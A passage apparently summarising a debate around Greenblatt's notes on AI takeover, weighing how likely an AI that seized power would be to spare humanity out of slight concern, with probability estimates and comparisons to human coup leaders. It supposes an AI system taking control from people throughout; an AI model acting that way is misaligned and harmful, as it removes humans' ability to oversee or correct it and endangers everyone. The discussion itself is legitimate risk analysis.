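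Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however large that amount turned out to be. People often show such concern, and he doubted that even fairly strict utilitarians would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter thought this was a poor description of systems that developers train by rewarding results. Their disagreement matches the difference in the earlier models between rulers with diminishing returns and rulers with constant returns.

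The participants disagree most about whether an AI system that took over would care at all. Greenblatt put the chance at 85%, while a reader of his notes put it at 10–15% at most. If we keep Greenblatt's 20% chance that slight concern would fail to save people, the chance of people being spared for this reason is about 70% with his figure and about 8–12% with the reader's. Most of the reader's figure came from the possibility that aliens would one day reward the system for having kept us alive. He gave only about 1% to the system caring because of its training, since he thought developers who could instil real concern for people would probably also have prevented the takeover.

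Greenblatt's side points out that people give some weight to the wishes of other intelligent beings although evolution did not specifically select for this, so AI systems might acquire a similar concern by accident. A critic called this generalising from one example, because minds that develop differently may want different things. Another commenter thought a milder attitude, respect for other beings' boundaries, was enough. An AI system that had learned this respect from human culture might leave people alone because they were already here, even if it would never have chosen to create them.

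Human kindness is stronger evidence about a human conqueror than about an AI, because he would belong to the species that showed it. He still may not share it, because a takeover may select for people who don't. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed to another difference, in the takeover itself, arguing that leaders of coups limit the killing because they want people to rule over, while an AI system wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off minerals need few citizens, yet their coups are often fairly bloodless. Someone else answered that such rulers still fear sanctions, which would stop them from selling the minerals. A human conqueror with machines to do the mining and nobody to sell to wouldn't have that reason for restraint either, but he might still want people to rule over.
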